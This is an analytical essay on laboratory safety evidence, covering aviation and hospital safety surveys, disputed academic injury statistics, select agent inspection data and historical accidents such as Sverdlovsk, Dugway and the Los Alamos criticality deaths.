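*Stanford-VA Palo Alto Survey Examines Health Care Workers' Attitudes Toward Safety* (Singer, 2003) explains that the team chose hospitals partly for their efforts to promote patient safety. This choice should have narrowed the gap between hospital staff and naval aviators. But 85% of the aviators replied and only about half of the hospital staff did, and nobody knows what the other half thought. When Singer, Gaba and others repeated the comparison in 2007 with many more hospitals, the aviators again did about three times as well on average. One hospital nevertheless matched the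 naval average, so there was some overlap between the two types of organization.

The Navy's survey answers are less reliable than the response rate suggests. O'Connor, Buttrey and colleagues (2011), in *Identifying and addressing the limitations of safety climate surveys*, examined 110,014 completed Navy questionnaires from 2000 to 2009. They had planned to test whether the questions measured what the designers intended, but found so many careless answers that they wrote about those instead.

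On more than half of the forms, the aviator gave the same rating to at least 40 of the 52 statements. On 8%, all 52 ratings were identical. About half of the forms whose completion time the Navy recorded took under ten minutes, and the quick ones were the most uniform. The questionnaire contained one statement twice, word for word, and the answers to the two copies matched less closely than they should have.

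Most of the statements described something good, so an aviator who rushed through ticking "agree" every time would look satisfied. A few described something bad, such as leaders who allow people to cut corners. On five of these, 16% of answers were unfavorable, compared with about 4.5% across the whole questionnaire. O'Connor and colleagues attributed this at least partly to confusion. Some aviators may really have had such leaders, though, and the data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

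The Navy made the questionnaire compulsory in 2004, and answers became more uniform after that. This weakens the 2007 repeat more than the 2003 comparison, which used older answers. Wider doubts apply to both. *Measuring Safety Climate in Aviation*, a review of 23 studies, found that most did not try to check whether their questionnaires could distinguish safer organizations from less safe ones.

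The survey of aviators and hospital staff modestly supports the idea that military crews do well at visible, well-practiced tasks, but applying it to a weapons laboratory would be a stretch. Aviators repeat practiced maneuvers under close supervision, and a serious mistake can kill them. Hospital staff treat patients who are already sick, and the patient usually suffers from their mistakes. A scientist who tries a new reaction or alters a virus is often doing something for the first time, with no rehearsed procedure.

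### The claim that university laboratories are 11 times as dangerous

In 2013, senior executives of Dow Chemical, DuPont and Corning wrote a letter to *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society. They said statistics from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) showed that researchers were 11 times as likely to get hurt in an academic laboratory as in an industrial one, and they called the facts "unequivocal."

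Jyllian Kemsley, an editor at the magazine, asked the executives how they had calculated the number. The chemistry blog post *a very good point by jyllian kemsley* (Chemjobber, 2013) quotes her finding that they had compared the injury rate for entire academic institutions with the rate for all of Dow. The university rate included groundskeepers and dining-hall staff, so their injuries counted toward the reported danger of academic chemistry.

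Laboratories can be a small part of a university's injury total. Ménard and Trant cite a study of Iowa State University in which laboratories accounted for 18.4% of the incidents reported between 2001 and 2014. Many accidents in academic laboratories also do not involve researchers. In an older study of 574 accidents at 13 Colorado institutions, 81% happened in teaching laboratories and 13% in research laboratories.

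The industrial side of the comparison was also unrepresentative, because Dow was unusually safe. Backus (2016), in *Source of the OSHA statement*, a discussion among laboratory safety specialists, pointed out that the same method would make DuPont and Corning, whose executives had signed the letter, three to five times as dangerous as Dow. Including factory workers was not the problem, since a Dow safety manager told Kemsley that the company's research laboratories had about the same injury rate per employee as the company overall.

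Backus, who ran safety at Washington University in St. Louis, told the letter's lead author, William Banholzer of Dow, that it would be fairer to compare the college sector with the chemical manufacturing sector. This would avoid using one exceptional company to represent an industry. It would still compare cooks and groundskeepers with plant operators, because the national statistics do not report research laboratories separately in either sector. The comparison could therefore show that universities have higher or lower injury rates than manufacturers without showing how safe scientists are in either sector.

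The original ratio of 11 is sensitive to its assumptions, which the table changes one at a time to make a rough correction. Purely for illustration, the last two rows assume that a third of a university's working hours are in laboratories and that Iowa State's share of incidents is typical. They also assume that laboratories at DuPont and Corning are about as safe as the rest of each company, as they are at Dow.

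| Comparison | Ratio of injury rates |
|---|---|
| Whole universities against Dow, as in the letter | 11 |
| Whole universities against DuPont or Corning | 2.2 to 3.7 |
| University laboratories against those at DuPont or Corning | 1.2 to 2.0 |
| The same, if universities miss half of their laboratory injuries | 2.4 to 4.0 |

Laboratories with 18.4% of the incidents and 33% of the hours have about 55% of the university's average incident rate, which gives the third row. If only a tenth of the hours were in laboratories, their rate would be almost twice the average. The true ratio could therefore be close to one or well above four, and the letter's data aren't enough to narrow that range.

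Backus said the injury rate in Washington University's laboratories was much lower than the rate for the university as a whole. Robin Izzo, Princeton's safety director, wrote in the same discussion that several universities had compared themselves with companies known for strong safety programs and found no significant difference. Both had an interest in defending universities, and universities with poor records had less reason to make such comparisons or mention the results.

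Banholzer disputed Backus's figures, replying that most universities leave students and contractors out of their injury data. This is a fair objection, and it may mean that universities look safer than they are. But it doesn't support the figure of 11, because the letter used data with the same gap.

*Chemical & Engineering News* attached a correction in August 2016, more than three years after the letter. *There are no available national statistics about injury and illness rates specifically* (Chemjobber, 2016) reproduces the correction. The claim had already spread to other publications, including *Chemistry World*, where Evans's *Just how safe is working in a laboratory?* repeated it without the objection. James Kaufman, a laboratory safety consultant, had earlier put the accident rate in academic laboratories even higher, at 10 to 100 times the industrial rate. He told Backus that his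 estimates came from surveys of a few chemistry departments in the 1980s.

The executives may still have been right that companies are safer. The Schröder survey also suggests this, and Backus, Banholzer and Kaufman all agreed that attitudes in academic laboratories needed to improve. There is decent evidence that academic researchers are less careful about wearing goggles than those in companies, but not for the much stronger claim that they are 11 times as likely to get hurt.

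### Whose injuries the statistics leave out

US private employers recorded 2.3 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2025, according to *Fewer Injuries, Fewer Counters* (Gelman, 2026), a lawyer's commentary on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual survey. The total of 2.4 million cases was the lowest since the series began in 2003. Gelman doubts that the count still reflects what happens in workplaces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) told some employers that a "program change" had removed their establishments from that year's survey. Dropping establishments does not necessarily bias a rate, but it leaves less data on small industries.

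The total also depends on factors that have little to do with dangerous work. Recorded illnesses jumped to 544,600 in 2020, when employers logged Covid-19 cases, and had fallen to 109,400 by 2025. A laboratory whose staff caught Covid-19 from one another at work could look worse than one that had a small explosion but no injuries.

Official figures omit unpaid students, which is the largest gap in the university data. Izzo noted that some universities count graduate students on stipends and others do not, so two universities with identical accidents can publish different rates. Some states have safety laws that protect students as well as employees, according to NSTA, an association of science teachers, but many students do not have this protection. A company chemist doing the same experiment as a student would always be an employee.

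Federal OSHA has no authority over state employees, so a workplace safety agency covers a professor at a state university only if the state runs its own program, as California does. Izzo wrote that most universities, public or private, are also exempt from routine reporting, although the government asks them to report voluntarily.

Military programs barely appear in these statistics. The Bureau's survey excludes federal agencies, which keep separate injury records, and OSHA's rules do not cover uniformed personnel. The Department of Energy enforces its own worker safety rules on the contractors at nuclear weapons laboratories such as Los Alamos. These systems have different inspectors and different incentives to report, so their injury rates are not directly comparable.

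People also fail to report injuries that the rules do cover. In the studies that Ménard and Trant reviewed, 25% to 38% of laboratory staff had an accident or injury that they did not report to their supervisor. No equally good figure exists for company or military laboratories, so nobody can correct for differences in underreporting.

Better reporting would help with ordinary injuries but much less with the rare disasters that make dual-use technology a public concern. Ménard and Trant quote a safety engineer's estimate that chemical plants and similar industries have a few deaths in hundreds of millions of working hours. At one death per 100 million hours, a laboratory of ten people who each work 2,000 hours a year would have about one death every 5,000 years. A campus with 5,000 laboratory workers would have one about every ten years, and it would take decades to notice that its risk had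 doubled.

Injury rates count cuts, falls and burns, which happen often enough to compare. But preventing falls takes different precautions from keeping a pathogen inside a building, so a laboratory with an excellent injury record can still have a broken air filter.

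## Inspections and incident registers in pathogen laboratories

Federal inspectors check the air filters at American laboratories that hold select agents. They apply the same regulations to companies, universities and government bodies, all of which fit the health department's (HHS) definition of a regulated "entity". These laboratories therefore offer the closest thing to a fair comparison of how well each type of institution handles dangerous material.

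### One set of rules for everyone

To hold a select agent, an institution must register with the Federal Select Agent Program and list the pathogens it wants, the rooms it will use, the work it plans and everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before the program approves the registration, which the institution must usually renew at least every three years. They also return, sometimes without warning, to check that the institution has fixed earlier problems.

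According to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, everyone who will have access submits two fingerprint cards for a background check by an FBI unit. In 2024, the unit identified 18 people whom the law barred from access, most often because they were in the country illegally or had a serious criminal conviction. The rules are stricter for "Tier 1" agents, the ones that could do the most damage in an attack, such as anthrax and Ebola. *Trimming tiers* lists extra requirements for these agents, including three security barriers and continuing checks on whether staff are suitable.

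All of these laboratories must report a release, even if nothing leaves the building. A bite from an infected animal and a spill outside a safety cabinet both count as releases.

The test is not perfectly fair. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* notes that the Defense Department and other agencies add stricter programs of their own. A military laboratory may therefore do well partly because its department has already checked it. Inspectors may also differ in what they notice, and a federal committee, FTAC (2015), recommended work to make inspections more consistent.

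The regulators also run laboratories. The agriculture department inspects the CDC's laboratories so that the CDC doesn't regulate itself, according to the health department inspector general's *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017). In October 2017, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, still criticized the lack of independent oversight and concluded that the Federal Select Agent Program did not meet the office's key elements of effective oversight, The Scientist reported.

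### Companies had the worst inspection scores

*Characterization of Departures from Regulatory Requirements Identified During Inspections* (Bjork and Sosin, 2017) provides the most useful comparison by type. It covers 296 inspections that CDC inspectors led in 2014 and 2015. The inspectors recorded 2,267 departures from the biosafety and security rules, or about eight per inspection. Each departure was given a risk level and a score for apparent severity, and the scores were then added up for each inspection.

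A later guide from the Federal Select Agent Program, *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, ranks departures by severity. It rates repeated releases that an institution has done too little to prevent as serious, ignoring the procedure for putting on protective equipment as moderate, and an inadequate warning sign as low.

The table sets the median scores beside staffing figures from the program's 2024 report.

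| Type | Median risk score per inspection, 2014–15 | Institutions, 2024 | Access approvals, 2024 | Approvals per institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 17 | 39 | 1,221 | 31 |
| Private non-profit | 13 | 12 | 752 | 63 |
| University | 10 | 82 | 3,517 | 43 |
| Federal government | 10 | 31 | 2,763 | 89 |
| State or local government | 8 | 66 | 972 | 15 |

Companies came out worst, although they had led universities on lab coats, goggles and risk forms in the 2012 survey of scientists.

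Size does not seem to explain the companies' score. The scores are totals, and inspectors have more to find at a bigger institution, but companies had fewer approved people per institution than universities did, and about a third as many as federal bodies. Size may help to explain the low score of state and local laboratories, which are much smaller. The staffing figures are about ten years newer than the scores, though the mix of institutions has hardly changed since 2015.

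The most dangerous work doesn't explain the companies' score either. Inspections of BSL-4 laboratories had a median biosafety score of 13, compared with 5 for other inspections, but none of the eight institutions with BSL-4 approval in 2024 was a company. Five were federal, two were academic and one was a private non-profit. Only 41% of companies had approval for BSL-3 work, compared with 84% of universities. Companies may still do work that is harder to manage, such as making large batches or testing products for many clients, and the median scores don't adjust for this.

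Another possibility is that companies received different kinds of inspection. New applicants do badly in inspections, with a median of 33 findings from 2013 to 2015, according to HHS OIG. But the CDC carried out only four such inspections in 2014 and 2015, too few to change the median for companies much. Surprise inspections could matter more if companies received them unusually often.

Chance may also have affected these figures. Companies made up about 16% of the institutions registered with the CDC, so their median probably comes from fewer than 50 inspections, and the figure for non-profits from about 15.

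The most likely reason for the contradiction is that the survey and the inspections measured different things. Scientists in the survey described their own habits, while inspectors look at buildings, locks and records. The largest group of biosafety problems involved equipment and facilities (28%), and the largest group of security problems involved restrictions on access (33%). A company can get its chemists to wear goggles by insisting on it, but a new ventilation system costs money. The survey and the inspections may also have covered different kinds of companies. If many select agent companies are small, their scores would fit the economists' prediction that firms with little to lose take fewer precautions, but nobody has broken down the scores by company wealth.

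The federal score also has problems. The agriculture department inspects the CDC's laboratories, so a study of CDC-led inspections should leave them out. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2014 CDC staff failed to inactivate anthrax bacteria properly and contaminated a harmless flu strain with the highly dangerous H5N1. The score also doesn't separate out military laboratories such as Dugway, the Army site that mistakenly shipped live anthrax.

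The scores are decent evidence that companies are not safer at everything. They are weaker evidence that companies are more dangerous, because the scores count broken rules, not accidents.

### Surprise visits

Inspectors found worse problems when they arrived unannounced. In Bjork and Sosin's data, 21% of the biosafety problems found on unannounced visits were in the upper risk levels, compared with 12% on announced visits. For security problems, the figures were 18% and 7%.

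The number of problems follows a more complicated pattern. HHS OIG counted all the findings from 500 CDC inspections between 2013 and 2015, including types that Bjork and Sosin left out.

| Purpose of inspection | Median findings, announced | Median findings, unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing a registration | 13 (262 inspections) | 22 (11 inspections) |
| Checking that earlier problems were fixed | 14 (66) | 9 (64) |
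| Following up a specific compliance issue | 5 (5) | 9 (20) |
| All inspections, including other types | 13 (405) | 10 (95) |

Surprise inspections produced fewer findings overall than announced ones because most were follow-up checks on earlier problems, and inspectors found less on these than on announced follow-ups. In renewal inspections, which cover an institution's whole program, surprise visits produced many more findings than announced ones.

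The gap for renewals suggests that some laboratories tidy up when they know an inspector is coming. But the gap is based on only 11 surprise visits, and the CDC had no formal policy for deciding when to give notice. If inspectors chose laboratories they already distrusted for surprise visits, the gap would overstate the effect of notice.

Only 9% of inspections in 2013 and 2014 were unannounced, partly because the CDC was using its visits to teach staff about new rules. The share rose to 40% in 2015. The results of an announced inspection partly reflect how well an institution prepares for it, which would favor institutions with full-time compliance staff over a small company or a lone professor.

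### Reports of releases

Between 2013 and 2015, registered institutions sent the CDC 341 reports, 287 of which concerned releases. The most common were leaks from primary containment, spills, and failures of protective equipment, such as torn gloves. Only one release led to a confirmed illness.

In HHS OIG's analysis, 201 of the 275 institutions reported nothing in three years, while one filed 56 reports. If the 341 events had been spread randomly across the institutions, only about 80 would have had none. Some of the difference must come from how much work each institution does, since a laboratory that keeps a few vials in a freezer has little chance of a spill. But CDC officials worried that institutions with no reports for years were failing to report incidents and might be more dangerous than those that did report them.

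Incident reports can't show whether an institution that files none is safe. An inspector could get a better idea of whether an institution had few accidents or hid them by comparing its reports with its records of damaged gloves, medical visits and experiments.

In 2024, the program received reports of 273 releases, 190 of them from unregistered laboratories. These are often hospital or diagnostic laboratories whose staff handle a patient's sample before they know what is in it. Registered institutions reported the other 83, and 69 of their staff received medical monitoring or treatment. Nobody became ill from any of the releases. Registered institutions reported about one release a year for every three institutions, roughly the same rate as in 2013–15, although changes in reporting practice may hide a real trend.

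The program does not break down the 83 releases by type of institution, so accident rates cannot be calculated separately for companies, universities and federal bodies, even though these laboratories are the best regulated in the comparison. The program already publishes access approvals by type, so doing the same for releases would be a small step. If releases were proportional to approvals, universities would have had about 32 of the 83, federal bodies 25 and companies 11. Approvals are a crude measure of the opportunity for a release, but large departures from those numbers would still be worth investigating.

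A newer Federal Select Agent Program summary, covering 2025, counts 164 final inspection reports, which included only two findings that required immediate action. It still has no breakdown by type.

Reports of missing material usually reflect record-keeping problems. *Pathogen Security* describes 88 reports of losses between 2004 and 2010. Investigators confirmed one, the loss of a fungus that a shipping company had destroyed. Registered and unregistered laboratories reported no thefts in that period or in 2024.

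The program also points out that no worker in a regulated laboratory has died from select agent work since the program began in 2003. A University of Chicago researcher did die of plague in 2009, but he was working with a weakened strain that the regulations exempt. IAPS's *Catching bugs*, a study of the program as a possible model for regulating AI, concludes that the program's overall effect seems to have been positive. Without similar laboratories outside the program for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the good record is due to regulation.

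### Catalogs of accidents

Researchers have also tried to collect reports of accidents from every public source they can find. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (2022) lists 71 events involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or need similar safeguards. Manheim and Lewis searched academic papers, news stories, government reports and documents that campaigners obtained through public records requests.

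By their labels, 52 of the events happened in research, nine in biodefense and six in weapons programs, while two were terrorist attacks and two had another or an unclear origin. Only two of the six weapons events were accidents: the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union in 1979 and an alleged leak in Russia in 1999. The other four were alleged attacks or human experiments, so the counts don't show that research is almost nine times as accident-prone as weapons work.

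The labels are also unreliable. Manheim and Lewis labeled an event "research" if it fell outside state biodefense and weapons work, or if they did not know the details. For 15 of the 52 research events, the table lists neither the laboratory nor the kind of institution that ran it.

Some of the other rows look wrong. The table classes the 1978 smallpox death at the University of Birmingham's medical school as biodefense and describes smallpox as a bacterium. It classes an accident at Taiwan's National Defense University as research. It does the same with a 2004 accident at Plum Island, an American animal disease laboratory, although it classes five earlier accidents there as biodefense. Correcting these rows would move only a handful of events between categories, so the errors matter less than the 15 unknowns.

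Hardly any of the events in the table are listed as happening in a company's laboratory. One partial exception is Pirbright, a British site that a vaccine company shared with a public institute. American universities account for at least 19 events, including four at Texas A&M. Much of this difference probably comes from the sources, because state records laws let campaigners demand documents from a public university, while a private company can usually refuse.

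Military secrecy also hides accidents. Manheim and Lewis cite a later review of medical records that found 423 infections in the American weapons program at Fort Detrick between 1943 and 1969. That is about six times the number of events in their whole catalog, and it comes from a single program in an earlier period. The Army kept the deaths from these infections secret until Congress pressed it near the end of the Vietnam War.

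Even open sources overlap little. A 2019 review of papers in PubMed, the main medical database, found only three of the 71 events on Manheim and Lewis's list. Many accidents that campaigners uncovered were missing from the select agent program's reports to Congress for the same years. Manheim and Lewis call their list a very low estimate of how often such events happen, even in the United States, where records are best.

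They also explain why people don't report incidents. A worker may expect blame even after taking every precaution, the laboratory may lose its funding, and the government that sponsors it may fear embarrassment. These reasons apply to militaries, firms and universities, and are consistent with the unreported injuries in the 2012 survey.

Another catalog, summarized by Garbuglia and colleagues, is a scoping review (a broad survey of published work) of accidents worldwide from 2000 to 2021. It found 309 incidents involving 51 pathogens. Eight of the incidents were fatal. The reviewers attributed 69.3% of all the incidents to procedural errors by staff.

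That percentage deserves some suspicion, as INSAG's first verdict on the Chernobyl operators did, because published papers may report a visible mistake, such as a pricked finger, but leave out the shortage of time or training behind it. Garbuglia and colleagues themselves link many errors to poor training. They think this is a particular problem in universities, where students do work that trained technicians might otherwise do.

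The evidence that universities have more accidents is much weaker. Garbuglia and colleagues cite an estimate of about 2.5 incidents a week in academic BSL-2 laboratories, but do not say how many laboratories or workers it covers. That many incidents would be a serious problem on one campus but remarkably few for a whole country.

In many countries, better reporting would have to start with a change in the law. Garbuglia and colleagues note that the lack of mandatory reporting, and of penalties for not reporting, probably keeps the number of known incidents well below the real number. They want an independent international body to audit high-containment laboratories. The audits would help with safety and, if the auditors published results by type of institution, would also make it easier to compare militaries, firms and universities.

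### Privately funded research

The select agent regulations apply regardless of who pays for the work. They also require permission for certain experiments, such as giving a listed pathogen drug resistance that could make the disease harder to control. In 2024, the program received two requests for permission, both to produce versions of botulinum toxin, and approved them.

The select agent regulations cover only listed agents. Seasonal influenza and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis are not on the list, though both spread from person to person. Most other federal rules on risky biology are conditions of federal funding. The main guidelines on genetically altered organisms, for example, bind institutions that receive money for such research from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). According to HHS OIG, select agent inspectors also use these guidelines, so the guidelines reach private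 companies that hold listed agents. A company that works only with unlisted agents and takes no NIH money can choose whether to follow them.

Recent policy has widened the difference between the rules for public and private work. In May 2025, an executive order told agencies to suspend federally funded research that it called dangerous gain-of-function research, which includes some experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, published by CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota research center, reports both the shutdown and tighter control of foreign partnerships.

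The order also asked officials for a plan to cover research that receives no federal money, and for a proposal to Congress if they lacked the legal power to carry it out. Without power over that research, stricter conditions on public funding could push some experiments toward private sponsors, where regulators are less likely to hear about them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues more broadly that the American system cannot detect and respond to certain kinds of threats because of its structure.

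This gap also distorts comparisons between institutions. A university that loses control of an altered flu virus may have to report it to the NIH, while a privately funded company may have no federal biosafety office to report to. The fact that companies rarely appear in the catalogs is therefore very weak evidence that they have few accidents.

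## Accident investigations in military programs

Incident registers count accidents but rarely record their causes. An inquiry into a single accident can establish who knew of the danger, who ignored it and what changed afterward. Military programs have been the subject of some of the most detailed inquiries and some of the longest cover-ups. The known cases are not a fair sample because they exclude accidents that are still secret. Manheim and Lewis observe that most known pathogen accidents came to light only in retrospect, often because someone else revealed them. The known cases can therefore show how military programs fail, but cannot reliably show how often.

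### Anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. The army had a microbiology facility there called Compound 19. According to the newspaper Dawn, the military did not notify civilian authorities, and hospitals were told only to prepare for an unspecified infectious disease. Doctors did not confirm anthrax until April 11. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB seized the hospital records.

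Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, describe how the cause of the outbreak became known. A Russian-language newspaper in West Germany printed the first report in October 1979. American intelligence agencies soon concluded that the facility had released spores by accident. The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to examine the evidence, and he doubted that conclusion. As late as 1989, he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. In May 1992, President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that military work had caused the outbreak. Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief when it happened, and he believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him.

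Meselson took a team to the city the next month. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team worked without the hospital records. They started with a list of 68 dead that the government had drawn up to compensate families, and checked it against gravestones, pathologists' notes and surviving hospital lists. They then asked relatives and friends where each victim had lived and worked. Of the 66 patients they could map, 60 had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometers long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away.

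The evidence points to Monday, April 2, as the date of exposure. Five victims lived and worked outside the strip but had attended classes for military reservists at a base inside it, and those classes began that day. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of April 2 but hardly ever during the rest of the month. The first recorded victim fell ill on April 4.

Skeptics had objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have made many more people ill near the fence than farther away. The team replied that a cloud widens as it drifts. They calculated that between 300 meters and 3 kilometers, the dose along the cloud's center fell by a factor of 40, but the total dose across its width fell by a factor of only four.

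American analysts had been right about the leak but had some details wrong. Because deaths continued for nearly two months, they assumed that the later victims had eaten infected meat. Meselson's team found that people could fall fatally ill up to 43 days after breathing in the spores.

The size of the release is still disputed. Meselson and his colleagues estimated that it was between a few milligrams and almost a gram, which is small enough to be consistent with defensive research. Veterans of the American weapons program thought it must have been pounds. Ken Alibek, a senior defector from the Soviet program, said that the compound produced anthrax on an industrial scale. People involved in the Soviet program later revealed that the immediate cause was a vent filter that maintenance staff had failed to replace.

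The accident led the Soviet military to move its anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, an isolated city in Kazakhstan, rather than end it. Scientists there developed a strain three times as lethal.

### Nerve agent and the sheep of Skull Valley

The US Army also denied responsibility for an accident, though less successfully. On March 13, 1968, a jet sprayed the nerve agent VX over Dugway Proving Ground, the Army's test range in the Utah desert. A valve on one of the jet's tanks apparently failed to close, so the plane kept releasing VX as it climbed. The next day, sheep began to die in Skull Valley, about 30 miles away. About 6,000 died or had to be put down.

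Ranchers and local veterinarians were the first to notice sheep dying in Skull Valley, Utah, in March 1968. The Army initially denied that it had tested any nerve agent weapon there, but a Utah senator released a Pentagon document about the test flight just over a week after it happened. The Army paid compensation without accepting liability. In 1970, its own researchers reported finding the nerve agent VX in snow and grass from the valley and called the evidence incontrovertible, but their report did not become public until 1998.

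The political reaction led Congress to place lasting restrictions on open-air testing of lethal chemical agents in 1969, and the Army stopped such tests at Dugway. The case fits the prediction that secret programs change when outsiders force them to, but outside pressure was much easier to apply in a country where a senator could publish a military document.

### Live anthrax sent as dead

In Dugway's next well-known accident, its laboratory shipped live anthrax for more than a decade. The laboratory grew anthrax, irradiated the spores to kill them and sent them to researchers developing defenses against biological weapons. On May 22, 2015, a private company told the CDC that it had found live spores in one of these shipments. Of the 86 batches Dugway had prepared since 2004, 33 were still in stock, and 17 of those contained live spores. The Government Accountability Office's *Biological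 Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) counts 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors. Nobody fell ill, but 31 laboratory workers took antibiotics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (2016). The public learned of the problem within days of its discovery.

The military investigated the anthrax shipments twice in 2015 and reached conclusions that are hard to reconcile. In July, a Defense Department committee could not find a single root cause. According to the trade publication Inside Defense, the committee found that staff seemed to have followed their protocols correctly, but that the protocols for irradiating spores, testing them and preventing contamination were deficient. CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* quotes the deputy defense secretary, who called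 the shipments "a massive institutional failure."

The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (December 2015) describes laboratory staff who did not always follow the rules, and others who manipulated or carelessly produced the certificates stating that the spores were dead. After earlier mishaps, managers had blamed outsiders or played down the seriousness in reports to headquarters. The investigators traced this "culture of complacency" back to at least 2008 and named 12 people, including two former commanders, but concluded that no individual or institution was directly responsible for the shipments.

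The two accounts could both be partly right, because the protocols were weak enough to fail even when staff followed them carefully. To prove that a batch contains no live spores, a laboratory would have to test the whole batch, which uses it up. Suppose it tests 5% of a batch that contains ten live, randomly distributed spores. The chance of missing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Even with 50 live spores, the test would miss them all about 8% of the time. Better managers could not have removed this uncertainty, but they might have investigated earlier mishaps and found the problem years before a customer did.

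Inspections had not uncovered the problem either. The Army's investigators found that laboratories prepared extensively for announced visits and tended to cut back their work with dangerous agents while inspectors were there. The inspectors read procedures and examined the rooms but did not review how staff produced the killed spores.

The problem also occurred outside the military. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) identified 21 incidents from 2003 to 2015 in which laboratories of various kinds failed to kill a pathogen completely. The Federal Select Agent Program had identified only ten of them. It referred some for further investigation, but not two that occurred in 2014 at its parent department, Health and Human Services.

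The Pentagon's inspector general had started to review the department's pathogen laboratories six months before the Dugway discovery. The inspector general's *Evaluation of DoD Biological Safety and Security Implementation* (2016) reports that the Army, Navy and Air Force each inspected laboratories by different rules. Some inspections duplicated one another and others never took place. Inspectors sometimes lacked training, and the department did not require anyone to check that problems stayed fixed.

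The Department of Defense put the Secretary of the Army in charge of pathogen safety across all the services and banned shipments of killed anthrax until 2017. By March 2018, it had carried out 18 of the 35 recommendations that GAO followed up, but it had no method for finding out whether they worked. The department's inspector general declared all 13 of its own recommendations closed in February 2019, but its *Followup Evaluation of Report DODIG-2016-078* (2020) found that the department had not fully implemented four of them. The new safety office had concentrated on advising and assisting the laboratories and had not established itself as their overseer.

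### The suspension at Fort Detrick

During these reforms, the Army's main infectious disease laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had an accident with its wastewater. The laboratory relied on a 65-year-old steam plant to kill any pathogens in the water before it flowed into a river, because a replacement that cost more than $30 million had broken down beyond repair in 2016. The journalist Alison Young recounts in *Did a Military Lab Spill Anthrax Into Public Waterways?* that staff knew the old basement tanks leaked near the top, so they tried to keep them only half full. They had clearly grown used to a fault, as NASA's engineers did with damaged seals.

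The arrangement failed when floodwater filled the basement in May 2018. On May 25, an outdoor tank sprayed an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 gallons of unsterilized waste over its containment wall, near a storm drain. An employee of the National Cancer Institute, which has a building nearby, reported the spill that morning. Army workers checked at noon, saw no leak and did nothing. The employee contacted the base again five days later with photographs, and the commanders responded. The Army took five swabs about a week after the spill, when it had rained, and announced that it had found no pathogens. It would not release the test reports.

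CDC inspectors had visited the plant every year without reporting a problem. The director of the CDC's select agent program had previously spent eight years in charge of compliance at the Army laboratory. He said he had not known of any corrosion or leaks while he worked there.

The CDC suspended the laboratory's registration on July 18, 2019, according to Army Times' *The CDC shut down an Army lab that's working on an Ebola vaccine* (2019). The public learned of the suspension about two weeks later from a local newspaper, according to The Scientist's *CDC Shuts Down Army Lab's Disease Research*. The CDC allowed limited work in November and fully restored the registration in March 2020.

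The U.S. Army (2020) attributed many of the problems to the steam plant's failure and said that employees' health had never been at risk. Inspection documents that the television station ABC7 received from the CDC contradict this. Someone had repeatedly stepped partway into a room without a respirator while colleagues worked on a primate on a necropsy table, which the CDC classed as an exposure to an airborne select agent. Other staff had propped open a door while removing large amounts of hazardous waste, which could have let contaminated air escape.

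Other evidence favors the laboratory. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Health and Safety Risks* (2010) found that infections among the laboratory's staff had fallen over the decades and that none had spread to the community. The council also cites a 2009 comparison of 22 military, academic, industrial and other government laboratories by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body. The board judged safety and security at the military laboratories to be at least as good as at others of similar size. This is one of the few direct comparisons between types of laboratory, but the Pentagon's own advisers made it, when Dugway was already shipping live anthrax. The council relied heavily on the laboratory's written procedures, which are weak evidence of what staff do in practice, such as whether they prop open doors.

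### Hand experiments and a hand-lifted control rod

In 1945, the University of California ran Los Alamos for the Army. Its physicists placed metal around a piece of plutonium by hand to reflect neutrons back into it and study how close it was to a chain reaction. On August 21, Harry Daghlian dropped a tungsten carbide brick onto the plutonium assembly, and the burst of radiation killed him within a month. The laboratory tightened its rules and barred people from doing these experiments alone.

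Nine months later, Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment to seven other people when the screwdriver he was using to hold apart two halves of a beryllium shell slipped. According to the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*, he stopped the reaction by knocking the halves apart with his hands. He died nine days later. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971) gives the cause of both accidents as "Hand stacking reflector."

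The first set of rules had left the dangerous part of the work unchanged. After Slotin's death, Los Alamos stopped all hands-on experiments of this kind and had its scientists operate the equipment remotely, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014). The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) dates the last accidental chain reaction in the United States to 1978 and attributes the record since then partly to better standards, sturdier designs and the sharing of lessons. American and Russian specialists jointly wrote a history of such accidents, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (2000).

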